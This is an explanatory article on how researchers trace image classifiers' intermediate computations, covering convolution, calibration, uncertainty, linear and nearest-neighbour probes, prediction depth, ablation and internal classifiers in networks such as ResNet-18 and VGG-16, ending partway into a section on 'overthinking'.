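# Visual traces of how image classifiers reach their predictions

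## What happens inside a convolutional classifier, and what can be recorded of it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a class, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine", with a probability. Through most of the 2010s, the most accurate classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic operations. The constants in those operations, called weights, come from training on labelled photographs. Many of the best-known networks were trained on ImageNet, whose competition version has 1.28 million training photographs in 1000 classes.

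A convolutional classifier has millions of weights, and a person learns almost nothing by reading them one by one. Researchers therefore record what the network computes between receiving an image and classifying it. A trace is a series of values or pictures collected at successive layers, or successive steps, while the network classifies one image. Some traces look much like a train of thought, with an early guess, a competing guess and a final choice. Experiments are needed to determine whether the resemblance is more than superficial.

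### From pixels to class scores

ResNet-18 is a convenient network to follow. It is the smallest of the ImageNet networks with residual connections described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value.

The first layer has 64 filters. Each filter is a small grid of weights, seven by seven for each of the three colours, or 147 weights in all. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats. The sums form a map of 112 by 112 numbers, which are high where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. Researchers call this map a channel and the numbers in it activations, and they usually treat a channel as a single unit.

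Because the same filter passes over the whole picture, a pattern that raises its output in one corner raises it in any other. In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) shows the benefit with a toy task of telling plus signs from circles. Two small networks were trained on shapes near the centre of the image, then tested on shapes near the corners. The convolutional network got all of them right, while the other, which had separate weights for every pixel, got 73.3% right.

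The ReLU then replaces every negative activation with zero. Without a nonlinearity like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and adding depth would gain nothing. Next, pooling slides a three-by-three window over each channel and keeps only the largest number at each position. This halves the map's width and height to 56 by 56 and makes the result less sensitive to small shifts of the object.

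Each filter in a later layer takes input from every channel of the layer before it. A three-by-three filter over 64 channels therefore has 576 weights, and it combines patterns from the previous layer instead of colours. In ResNet-18, the maps shrink in stages from 56 by 56 to 7 by 7 while the number of channels grows from 64 to 512, so later layers represent the position of a pattern in less detail and its kind in more.

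The layers between the first and the last are grouped in pairs, called blocks, and each block has a residual connection. If x is the block's input and F(x) is the output of its two convolutions, the block outputs ReLU(F(x) + x). He and colleagues introduced residual connections because plain networks got worse as they got deeper. On ImageNet, a plain 34-layer network had an error rate of 28.5%, compared with 27.9% for a plain 18-layer one. With residual connections, the 34-layer network's error rate fell to 25.0%. These connections also mean that most blocks modify their input rather than replace it. He and colleagues found that the changes are generally small, so it makes some sense for a trace to compare one block's output with the next.

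At the end, the network averages each of the 512 channels to one number. A final, fully connected layer then computes a weighted sum of those 512 numbers for each of the 1000 classes. This sum is the class's raw score, called its logit.

The layers of a classifier run in a fixed order, and each works on the results of earlier ones. The activations partway through are therefore intermediate results, but they are not reasons for the prediction. Training compares only the final probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the weights in all layers to reduce the error. It does not require a middle layer to represent a provisional class or a concept that has a name. If a researcher reports that the network "leaned towards fox" at layer eight, the word "fox" comes from a tool that the researcher attached to that layer. Later layers cannot send anything back to earlier ones while the image passes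 through, so the network cannot revise its earlier results.

### Confidence, certainty and calibration

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that all the values are positive and add up to one. For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their total is 11.11, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

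Confidence is the probability of the winning class, here 0.67. Unlike confidence, entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. It is the sum, over all classes, of −p ln p, where p is the class's probability. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K for K classes, when all are equally probable. In the example, the three terms are 0.271, 0.344 and 0.217, which add up to 0.832. Dividing by this maximum, here ln 3 or 1.099, puts entropy on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives 0.76. Certainty is one minus that figure, about 0.24.

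Two predictions can have the same confidence but different certainty. Probabilities of 0.67, 0.33 and 0 have the same confidence as before but a certainty of 0.42, because one class has zero probability.

Both also depend on the size of the logits, as multiplying them all by the same factor shows:

| Logits | Probabilities | Confidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
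| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Doubling the logits raises certainty from 0.24 to 0.60 without changing the ranking of the classes. If a trace shows certainty rising from layer to layer, the only cause may therefore be that the logits are getting larger.

Whether a confidence of 0.67 can be trusted depends on the classifier's calibration, which cannot be measured from a single image. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition, that out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. They measure departures from this with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. The error was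 16.5% for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 4.9% for LeNet, a much older and less accurate design.

Guo and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the ResNet's overconfidence. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence in those predictions, and this higher confidence carries over to new images. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a single constant called the temperature, which they fit on held-out images. (Doubling the logits is equivalent to a temperature of 0.5.) This cut the ResNet's calibration error to 1.3% without changing any predicted class.

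The 2017 finding does not hold for all neural networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers at the time were among the best calibrated, particularly those without convolutions. Calibration also varies among convolutional networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed, 2026) found that on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, a network derived from VGG-16 was more accurate than GoogLeNet but markedly overconfident. A ResNet-50 for brain scans in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) was instead slightly underconfident, which a temperature of about 0.62 corrected.

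A calibration correction fitted on one set of images may not work on another. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), researchers fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another, where the networks became more confident in their wrong answers. Calibration is best thought of as a property of a network together with a set of images.

### Two reasons for a low score

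A network may spread its probabilities over several classes because the image is ambiguous or because its training did not prepare it for that image. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) brought the technical terms into computer vision, using aleatoric uncertainty for noise in the observations and epistemic uncertainty for uncertainty about the model itself. *JUCAL* (2026) distinguishes the two by noting that aleatoric uncertainty would remain even for someone who knew the true probability of each class given the image. More training images of the same sort would not reduce it, whereas epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the training data grow. *Rethinking Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty for Active Open-Set Annotation* (2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on ordinary dogs and wolves, which has epistemic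 uncertainty about a bulldog or an Arctic wolf.

An experiment by Birchfield shows both problems. A small network was trained on four classes, with 400 photographs each of cats, dogs and cars, but only 90 of trucks. It labelled 68 of 150 test cats as dogs and 47 of 150 dogs as cats, which Birchfield attributes to visual similarity. It classified only 13 of 150 trucks correctly and labelled 103 as cars, apparently because it had too few examples of trucks. Ambiguity does not fully explain the cat and dog errors, because people can tell most cats from dogs, so a better network would also remove many of those errors.

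*Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, cautions that writers use the two terms inconsistently and that the boundary between them can be unclear. Ambiguous images also cause trouble for calibration because the standard methods assume one correct label per image, as *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out. If five of ten people call a blurred shape a cat and the other five call it a dog, the right answer is an even split, but the usual scoring counts one of the two labels as wrong. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore treats disagreement among human labellers as information about the image.

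Traces are hard to interpret in practice because a single set of softmax probabilities does not separate the two sources of uncertainty. An even split between cat and dog can come from a blurred photograph or from a sharp one of an unfamiliar breed. Worse, an unfamiliar image can also produce high confidence, and then nothing in the output indicates a problem.

### What researchers record, and what it can establish

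The main traces are class readings by layer, pictures of units, heat maps and attention paths. *Lecture 8*, a course lecture by Farhadi and Pratt (2026), covers many of the visual ones. Researchers get class readings by training simple classifiers, called probes, on one layer's activations to find out which class they can read there. Comparing these readings across layers gives the prediction depth, the earliest layer from which every probe agrees with the final answer. Feature visualisation synthesises an image that makes a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. Heat maps overlay the photograph and score each region by its supposed importance to the output. Attention paths exist only for classifiers that weight regions of the image in turn, such as the Continuous Thought Machine. The ImageNet version in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) runs the picture once through a convolutional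 backbone and then goes over the resulting features for 50 internal steps, or ticks.

Any of these can support three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that some information is present at a layer, a stronger one is that the network uses that information to reach its answer, and the strongest is that the picture shows how the network uses it.

Probes test whether information is present in a layer. If a simple classifier can predict "dog" from the activations of layer eight, those activations contain something correlated with dogs. But a powerful probe may work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the layer. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an unresolved dispute over how powerful probes should be: some researchers want the weakest possible probe, so that success reflects the layer, and others want the strongest, so that they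 don't miss information that is there. A common control is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on them from its accuracy on the real ones. Even so, high accuracy does not show that the network uses the information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, note that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) likewise treats intervention as the proper test of use.

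The basic intervention is ablation, in which a researcher removes, freezes or replaces part of the computation, runs the rest, and compares the new output with the old. The replacement may be zeros, average activations over many images, or activations from a different image, which is called activation patching. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. If a network is right on 80% of images, and on 60% after a channel is removed, that channel's score is 0.25. To test sufficiency, a researcher instead replaces everything except the part in question and measures how much performance remains. Both tests need a comparison with randomly chosen parts of the same size, since damage almost anywhere may reduce performance a little.

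Ablation results are easy to misread. The output may stay the same even if the network was using the ablated part, because another route through the network can carry the same information. A change in the output may occur because the replacement disturbed something else along with its target.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that how well a probe can recover information from part of a network is not a reliable guide to whether the network uses it there. The paper studies a vision transformer trained to count black shapes on a grid. This type of classifier cuts the image into patches and carries a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch, plus a class token that gathers evidence for the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count only poorly from the shapes' tokens, but moving one of these tokens from a run on an image with two shapes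 into a run on an image with one changed the answer from one to two. In the last layers, probes recovered the count from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but moving those tokens did not change the answer.

The evidence comes from 20 pairs of images and one network, which is not convolutional. The result for the last layers may also be partly due to the design, because by then the shapes' tokens can have little or no further effect on the class token. Still, anyone relying on a probe alone would have picked the wrong layers.

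The claim about how a network reaches its prediction needs the most evidence. A picture that shows the workings should let someone correctly predict what an intervention will do. For methods that score parts by importance, Barez and colleagues propose correlating the scores with the measured effects of ablating those parts. Pictures can also be tested on a network built so that its workings are partly known. Birchfield put a small white square in one corner of every car photograph in a training set of cats and cars. The resulting network classified 98% of test pictures correctly with the square and 63% without it, so it used the square, and a heat map that missed that corner would have been a poor account of this network. A heat map that highlights the corner locates the evidence but doesn't show what the layers do with it.

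## ResNet-18: the layer at which a prediction settles

The simplest probes, like the network's last layer, compute a weighted sum of the activations for each class and then apply a softmax. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained such linear probes at many layers of several networks without changing the networks. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

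In a trained ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of the ImageNet validation images. The error fell at almost every block, to 94% after the first, 76% after the seventh and 31% after the sixteenth and last. A layer cannot add information about the image, so Alain and Bengio attribute the improvement to the layers changing the form of the information. They illustrate this by printing a photograph of a lion next to a dump of the bytes in a file of the same picture. The bytes contain more information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph.

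Probe error can fall from one layer to the next before the network has learned anything. In a small network for handwritten digits, the linear probes' error dropped from 8% to 2% across layers that still had their random starting weights. Probes can also reveal layers that contribute nothing. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network, deliberately deeper than necessary, with a connection that bypassed the first half. It trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed half.

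All these figures are averages over many images. The 51% error after the thirteenth block of ResNet-50 does not show which photographs a probe can already classify there, or whether the predicted class for a given photograph changes in later blocks.

### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, used a row of probes to measure single images. Their probes are nearest-neighbour classifiers, and the procedure has three steps:

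1. Run the trained network on its training images and store the activations at each chosen layer.
2. Run it on the image of interest. At each of those layers, find the 30 training images whose activations are closest to the image's own, and take the most common label among them as the probe's prediction.
3. Find the prediction depth, the earliest layer from which every probe agrees with the network's final answer.

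Suppose the network's final answer is "cat" and there are five probes:

| Layer | 0 (input) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label among the 30 neighbours | dog | cat | dog | cat | cat |

The prediction depth is 3. The probe at layer 1 also gives "cat", but the one at layer 2 does not, so the agreement at layer 1 doesn't count. If all five probes gave "cat", the depth would be 0. The probes are compared with the network's answer, not the correct label, so a wrong prediction also has a depth.

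Depth leaves out much of the trace. The sequence dog, dog, dog, cat, cat also has a depth of 3, but its reading changes once instead of three times. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), which applies the same definition to networks for tabular data, therefore counts the changes separately. Depth also doesn't show how large each majority was. Baldock and colleagues record this as the probe's confidence, the share of the 30 neighbours that have a given label. If 17 are cats, the confidence in "cat" is 0.57.

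In ResNet-18, the probes are placed at the input, after the first normalisation step, at the end of each of the eight blocks and after the final softmax, so depth can range from 0 to 10. The softmax probe's prediction differs from the network's for fewer than one image in 10,000, and Baldock and colleagues assign no depth to those images.

They chose nearest-neighbour probes over linear ones for a practical reason. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network without residual connections, a linear probe could already separate all the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after the first convolution. Every training image would have settled almost at once, making the measure useless for them. Nearest-neighbour probes are less accurate until the network has gathered the images of a class close together, so the images settle at a wider range of layers. Probes with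 3, 10 and 30 neighbours gave similar accuracies, but the kind of probe matters a great deal. A depth of 3 means that the neighbours agree from layer 3 onwards, and a different kind of probe might give a different depth.

### Depth, accuracy and agreement between networks

Baldock and colleagues trained ResNet-18, VGG-16 and a fully connected network with seven hidden layers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). For each combination of network and dataset, they trained 250 networks, each time holding out a different random tenth of the training images, and another 25 on all the training images. Each image was therefore held out in about 25 of the 250 runs and used for training in the rest, so it has two average depths, one as an unseen image and one as a training image. The networks were not especially accurate, partly because they were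 trained without altered copies of the images. ResNet-18 reached 83% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100.

The depth at which a prediction settles matches fairly well how difficult a person would find the image. On ResNet-18, average depth was lowest for Fashion-MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Images whose predictions settled at the input looked typical of their class, while those whose predictions settled only at the softmax were confusing or mislabeled. Depths correlated strongly across training runs, and they agreed better between ResNet-18 and VGG-16 than between VGG-16 and the fully connected network.

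Predictions that settled early were also more often correct, on all four datasets. To separate correctness from stability, Baldock and colleagues defined an image's consensus class as the class that most networks choose when they have not trained on that image. The consensus-consistency is the share of networks that choose this class. If 20 of 25 networks classify a photograph as a cat and five as a dog, the consensus class is "cat" and the consensus-consistency is 0.8, even if the photograph shows a dog.

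The lower limit on this score fell roughly in a straight line as average depth increased. Images that settled early had a consensus-consistency close to 1, while images that settled late had scores ranging from low to high, so late settling is a weaker signal. The scores are slightly inflated because the same networks were used to determine the consensus and to measure agreement with it. In a further test that avoids some of this problem, Baldock and colleagues measured depth in one ResNet-18 and consensus-consistency in 24 others. The 24 still agreed more on images that settled early in the first network.

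That result holds for averages over many images. The result for a single image in a single network is probably quite noisy. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained 40 copies of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and compared several other scores of image difficulty. Even with scores averaged over five runs, switching to a different five moved the typical image by 3 to 10% of the ranking, or 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000. Their main comparison leaves out prediction depth, but depth probably has the same problem.

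Confident predictions also tend to settle in earlier layers than uncertain ones. The output margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest logits. A margin of 2 means that the winning class has e², or about 7.4, times the probability of the runner-up. The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the pixels that would alter the predicted class. To estimate it, Baldock and colleagues took the difference between the winning logit and each rival's, and divided it by the length of that difference's gradient with respect to the pixels. The smallest result over all rival classes was their estimate. On VGG-16 and CIFAR-10, with values averaged over 25 networks, depth had correlations of −0.70 with the logarithm of the output margin and −0.69 with that of the input margin. A correlation of −0.70 accounts for about half of the variance (0.70² = 0.49), so many images with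 the same depth have quite different margins, and a low depth is not a substitute for the confidence score.

Images that settle at early layers also tend to be the ones the network learns early in training. This is clearest in VGG-16 networks that Baldock and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 after replacing 40% of the training labels with random ones. A photograph of a frog mislabelled "truck", for example, tended to have frogs as its neighbours in the middle layers and trucks only in the last ones. During training, the network likewise predicted the original class for such images first and the random label later.

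### Four kinds of difficulty

An image can settle early when the network has trained on it and late when it has not, or the reverse. Baldock and colleagues used the two average depths to distinguish four extremes, shown here with the birds that ResNet-18 placed closest to each:

| Kind | Depth as an unseen image | Depth as a training image | Birds in CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Low | Low | Small garden birds |
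| Looks like a different class | Low | High | Birds in flight against a blue background |
| Ambiguous unless the label is given | High | Low | Ostriches |
| Ambiguous | High | High | Unclear photographs and rare types of bird |

For each kind, they took the 100 CIFAR-10 images closest to the extreme and averaged the probes' confidence at every layer, using networks that had not trained on those images. Most neighbours of easy images belonged to the correct class at the input, and this majority grew steadily from layer to layer. The curve for images that look like a different class had a similar shape, but the growing majority belonged to a wrong class. A bird against a blue sky, for example, had aeroplanes as its neighbours from the start. Someone who saw only the trace could not tell these images from easy ones, because the predictions for both settled smoothly and early.

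For images that are ambiguous unless the label is given, the correct class had a moderate lead in the early layers, but the consensus class, which was usually wrong, later overtook it. Ambiguous images had no clear majority in the early layers and only a moderate one later, which was the correct class for a sizeable share of them. Predictions varied between networks far more for these two kinds of image than for the other two.

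Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, deliberately made a network settle early on false evidence. They added a small white patch to pictures of handwritten Japanese characters, at a position that depended on the class, much as Birchfield did with the white square in car photographs. Predictions settled at an average depth of 1.06 in a VGG-16 trained on these pictures, compared with 5.25 in one trained on the originals. When the patches were removed, the first network's accuracy was about 8%, slightly worse than guessing among ten classes. The same happened with a real dataset of chest X-rays, in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube that treats it. Predictions settled earlier on average when all the patients with the condition had a drain than when none did. The chance that the network scored a random patient with the condition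 above a random healthy one was also much higher with a drain (0.94) than without (0.74).

Murali and colleagues suggest looking for a shortcut in the data when a task is hard for radiologists but many predictions settle in the first few layers. They could see the peak at these early layers within the first two passes through the training images, when accuracy still showed no sign of a problem. But the depth is only a reason for suspicion, and finding the shortcut itself, such as the drain or the patch, requires other methods.

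### Reading the answer at layer 4

The curves for images that are ambiguous unless the label is given suggest that the network's prediction is correct at an earlier layer and wrong by the output. Baldock and colleagues tested this on the 100 most extreme CIFAR-10 images of this kind. The nearest-neighbour probe at layer 4 classified 98% of them correctly, compared with 25% for the full ResNet-18.

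The choice of images explains much of this striking result. A network classifies nearly all its training images according to their labels, so if an image has a low depth when it is in the training set, its neighbours in the early layers have the correct label. If it has a high depth when it is unseen, its early neighbours disagree with the network's final answer, so that answer is wrong if the neighbours are right. Choosing the images that most fully meet both conditions therefore comes close to choosing those on which layer 4 is right and the network is wrong.

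The selection also needs the correct labels and hundreds of trained networks, so nobody could use it to decide whether to trust layer 4 for a new photograph. The 100 images are 0.2% of the 50,000 in the training set, so correcting another 73% of them would raise accuracy by only about 0.15 percentage points. Using layer 4 for every image would probably lower accuracy, because for most images the neighbours are more reliable in later layers. Baldock and colleagues do not propose a rule for deciding when to read an earlier layer.

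Other work supports the narrower point that middle layers can contain usable evidence that the final answer does not reflect. *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) attached more powerful probes to a VGG-19 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. On ordinary, unselected test images, the intermediate layers tended to give higher accuracy than the last one, though the difference was smaller for VGG-19. The probes themselves may account for part of the gain.

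### Training for a small margin

The correlation between depth and margin does not show whether one affects the other. Baldock and colleagues therefore trained a VGG-16 in a way that should produce small margins, and checked whether its predictions settled later. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the margin grows, so they replaced it with a hinge loss that penalises the network only when a wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one. The usual optimiser updates the weights after each small and therefore noisy batch of images, so they replaced it with one that uses all the images at every step and takes very small steps. Because each step then requires a lot of computation, they used only 4,096 images from two classes, horses and deer.

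| Loss | Images per update | Accuracy | Average output margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 256 | 87.6% | 16 |
| Cross-entropy | All 4,096 | 86.7% | 11 |
| Hinge | 256 | 83.9% | 0.06 |
| Hinge | All 4,096 | 69.5% | 0.0002 |

With both changes together, the margin was about 80,000 times smaller than with standard training, and the neighbours of the training images agreed with their labels only in the very last layers. Baldock and colleagues had predicted this. But accuracy also fell by 18 percentage points, on a task where guessing gets half the answers right, and in most layers the probes did hardly better than on an untrained network. The late settling may simply mean that most of the layers had learned very little.

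The third row of the table also counts against the idea that small margins cause late settling. The hinge loss with ordinary batches cut the margin by a factor of more than 250 with little loss of accuracy, yet the images' predictions did not shift to settling in the last layers. Another reason to doubt a direct effect is that dividing the weights and constants of the final layer by 100 would make every output margin 100 times smaller without changing the activations of any earlier layer. The margin and the settling layer probably both depend on something else, such as how similar an image is to others of its class. Baldock and colleagues also say that many unknowns may have contributed to the effect.

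### Displaying a whole test set

*Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova, 2025) presents DifficultyEyes, an interactive tool that helps researchers find the interesting images among thousands. It compares three measures of difficulty for each image: prediction depth, the share of neighbours with a different label when images are compared by raw pixels, and how often people disagreed with the official label. The third measure uses CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 people's answers for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

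The main display is a flow diagram with one column per layer. Each column contains one block per class, and the block's height is proportional to the number of images whose neighbours mostly belong to that class. Bands between the columns show how many images move from one class to another. Once an image has passed its prediction depth, it leaves the main flow and joins a separate block at the top or bottom of the column, depending on whether the final prediction is right or wrong. The main flow therefore contains only images whose predictions have not yet settled. Clicking on a block opens a table with the neighbours of each image at each layer.

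Meng and colleagues used it on a VGG-16 with an accuracy of 89.9%. Among the images that were easy on all three measures, they found some that the network had misclassified from an early layer on. These included a truck without its cab, which the network classified as a ship, and an aeroplane whose wings were hard to make out because it was seen directly from the side. For some other aeroplanes with low human and pixel difficulty, the network settled late and on the wrong class. Meng and colleagues inferred from the neighbours of two of these images that the network may have treated the vapour trail as a bird's neck or leg, or as a branch.

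These explanations are guesses based on the neighbours, and Meng and colleagues say they need further tests. An obvious test would be to erase the vapour trail and run the network again. The researchers also take the truck's very low depth as a sign that the network was highly confident in its mistake. The correlation of −0.70 makes this likely but does not establish it for a single image. Nobody has yet tested the tool with users. It computes neighbours approximately, from compressed activations, so its depths may differ slightly from those of the original method.

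One group of images resembles those in the layer 4 experiment. Many of the cat images in this group had mostly cats as neighbours in the inner layers, but the network finally classified them as something else. Meng and colleagues found these images by selecting ones with a similar pattern of difficulty across layers, which suggests that such cases are not just a product of how Baldock and colleagues selected their images.

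### How neighbourhoods change through the network

Prediction depth rests on the assumption that an image's neighbours change in an informative way from layer to layer. Doimo's doctoral thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), extends the paper *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) and measures this change directly in ResNet-152, a much deeper network of the same family. It uses neighbourhood overlap, the average share of an image's 30 nearest neighbours that are the same in two layers. If 27 of the 30 are the same on average, the overlap is 0.9. A variant measures the share of neighbours from the image's own class.

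Doimo used 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes. The first layer replaced about four fifths of each image's neighbours. After that the neighbours changed slowly, with an overlap of about 0.95 between one measured layer and the next, and at layer 142 still only 10% of them shared the image's class. That share rose to 72% over the next ten layers or so. Doimo compares this rise to nucleation, the sudden formation of crystals in a cooling liquid.

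At layer 97 the images had separated into two large groups, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of objects. After layer 142 these split into smaller groups, such as insects, birds or ships, and finally into single classes. The neighbours of a terrier photograph may therefore be animals of all sorts long before they are terriers. Prediction depth does not measure this progress because it counts only the exact class.

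The change looks sudden partly because of how it is measured. When Doimo trained linear probes on the same network and images, their accuracy rose almost in a straight line across the layers. A reader would conclude from the linear trace that the network works out the class gradually, but from the neighbour trace that it does so at the end. The traces differ because a linear probe can use a small difference between classes even when the images differ much more in other ways, whereas the neighbours change only when the class accounts for much of the distance between images.

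The dataset also matters. On CIFAR-10, the neighbours in ResNet-152 began to group by class from about layer 34, and in a vision transformer the change was more gradual even on ImageNet. Baldock and colleagues used only small images and no more than 100 classes. They expected their results to carry over to larger datasets, but on ImageNet most prediction depths in a very deep network might fall in the last few layers.

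Doimo's results also point to a weakness of neighbour probes in middle layers. Around layer 34, a few plain images, with a dot or a blob on an even background, were close to nearly everything else. One was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 photographs. A probe there would give many unrelated photographs some of the same neighbours, so its reading would depend partly on the labels of those few images.

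### Does a neighbour probe show what the network uses?

The distances, the 30 neighbours and their labels are part of the probe, because a convolutional network does not look up its training images when it classifies a new one. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses nearest neighbours in the layers of a ResNet-18 to show people which training images a prediction resembles, and describes those images as influencing the prediction. It is safer to say only that the prediction resembles them, because removing them from the training set might not change it.

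A depth of 0 means that the neighbours match the final answer when the comparison uses raw pixels, before the network has computed anything. Baldock and colleagues found this for most Fashion-MNIST images. It shows that the picture is easy to classify by comparison with others, but not where in the network the classification takes place. The network still applies all its layers to such a picture. Baldock and colleagues write that the prediction is "effectively" determined at its depth, and they do not expect that one could freeze the later layers without harm.

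The experiment with random labels shows how a probe can mislead about the layers' roles. The neighbours of a mislabelled image matched its random label only near the end of the network, which Baldock and colleagues took as support for the view that early layers learn general patterns and late layers memorise exceptions. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this view. They gave 10% of the training images a random wrong label and trained two ResNets and a vision transformer until the networks reproduced those labels. They then reset one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training. Resetting the last layers had little effect on predictions for the mislabelled images, even when the weights came from before the network had learned those images.

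In a stricter version, on a nine-layer ResNet, Maini and colleagues reset a single layer and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with the other layers fixed. For most layers, including the last few, the network again predicted nearly all the random labels, although the new layer had never received those images in training. The information needed to reproduce the labels must have been in the other layers. A failure to recover them would have been harder to interpret, since the retrained layer might have ended up with different weights. They also switched off the most important channels one by one until the prediction for an image changed. This took about 5 channels for a mislabelled image and 16 for a correctly labelled one, and in both cases the channels were spread over similar layers.

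The probe readings and the interventions are compatible, because an early layer can preserve the small details that distinguish one frog photograph from all others, and later layers can turn those details into the answer "truck". The photograph's neighbours would then be trucks only at the end. A late prediction depth therefore shows where the probe can detect a class, which may not be where the network stores the information it needs to predict that class.

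Murali and colleagues provide the best evidence that prediction depth is a guide to which features a network uses. They stacked pairs of pictures so that either half was enough to predict the class during training. They had already measured the average depth of each type of picture, and expected a ResNet-18 to rely on the half with the lower depth. To check, they blanked out the top half. With CIFAR-10 photographs (average depth 6.8) above Fashion-MNIST clothing (3.9), accuracy stayed at 99%, so the network had been using the clothing. With handwritten digits (2.2) above the same clothing, accuracy fell to 51%, which is chance level for two classes. Five of the six pairs gave results this clear. In the sixth, which had characters with a planted patch (1.1) above digits (2.2), accuracy fell to 69% on average and varied widely between runs.

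Here the intervention had the effect expected from prediction depth, but the result covers only whole sets of pictures and the choice between two sources of evidence. Testing a single photograph in the same way would mean disturbing the layers after its prediction depth and checking whether its prediction stays the same more often than that of an image whose prediction settles later. Baldock and colleagues did not run this test.

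## VGG-16 with added internal classifiers: predictions that change on the way

Prediction depth is a single number that leaves out the answers the probes gave before the prediction settled. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras studied earlier answers like these in a slightly older paper, *Shallow-Deep Networks* (2019). They attached small classifiers to the middle layers of ordinary convolutional networks, so that one pass over an image produces several predictions, each with its own probabilities.

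### Where the classifiers sit and how they are trained

Their main example is a VGG-16 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. They counted the arithmetic operations in a full pass and attached internal classifiers after the layers closest to 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90% of the total. With the network's own output, there are seven predictions per image.

Each internal classifier first reduces any channel larger than 4 by 4 to that size, using a learned mixture of maximum and average pooling. A single fully connected layer then computes the logits. Kaya and colleagues kept the classifiers this simple to follow the network's predictions without adding much processing.

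They trained the classifiers in two ways. In the first, they froze the finished network and trained only the internal classifiers on the correct labels, so the classifiers act as probes and the network's final predictions don't change. In the second, they trained the network and the classifiers together from scratch, minimising a weighted sum of all seven losses. The original VGG-16 had an accuracy of 58.6%. The sixth internal classifier reached 59.3% with the frozen network and 63.1% with joint training. Joint training produces a different network, so only the frozen version gives a trace of the original one.

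Joint training also partly determines what the trace looks like, as *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) shows for ResNets. Suppose training minimises the final loss plus γ times the loss of each internal classifier. Every classifier with a loss above ε then adds at least γε to the total. If training brings the total down to J, at most J/(γε) classifiers can have such a loss, however deep the network is. With J = 2, γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the limit is 20. The paper's proof that J stays bounded as depth grows covers only training images and assumes that the achievable loss shrinks exponentially with depth. In its experiments on CIFAR-10, networks with 18, 36 and 54 blocks did have similar loss curves. So if predictions settle early in a jointly trained network, the training objective is part of the reason.

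### Correct answers that later disappear

Kaya and colleagues say that a network "overthinks" an image if any internal classifier gives the correct class before the final layer. They call overthinking wasteful because the remaining layers were unnecessary, and also destructive if the final answer is wrong. The word comes from human psychology but here describes only a pattern of predictions.

For the frozen VGG-16, the test images divide as follows, in percent of all test images:

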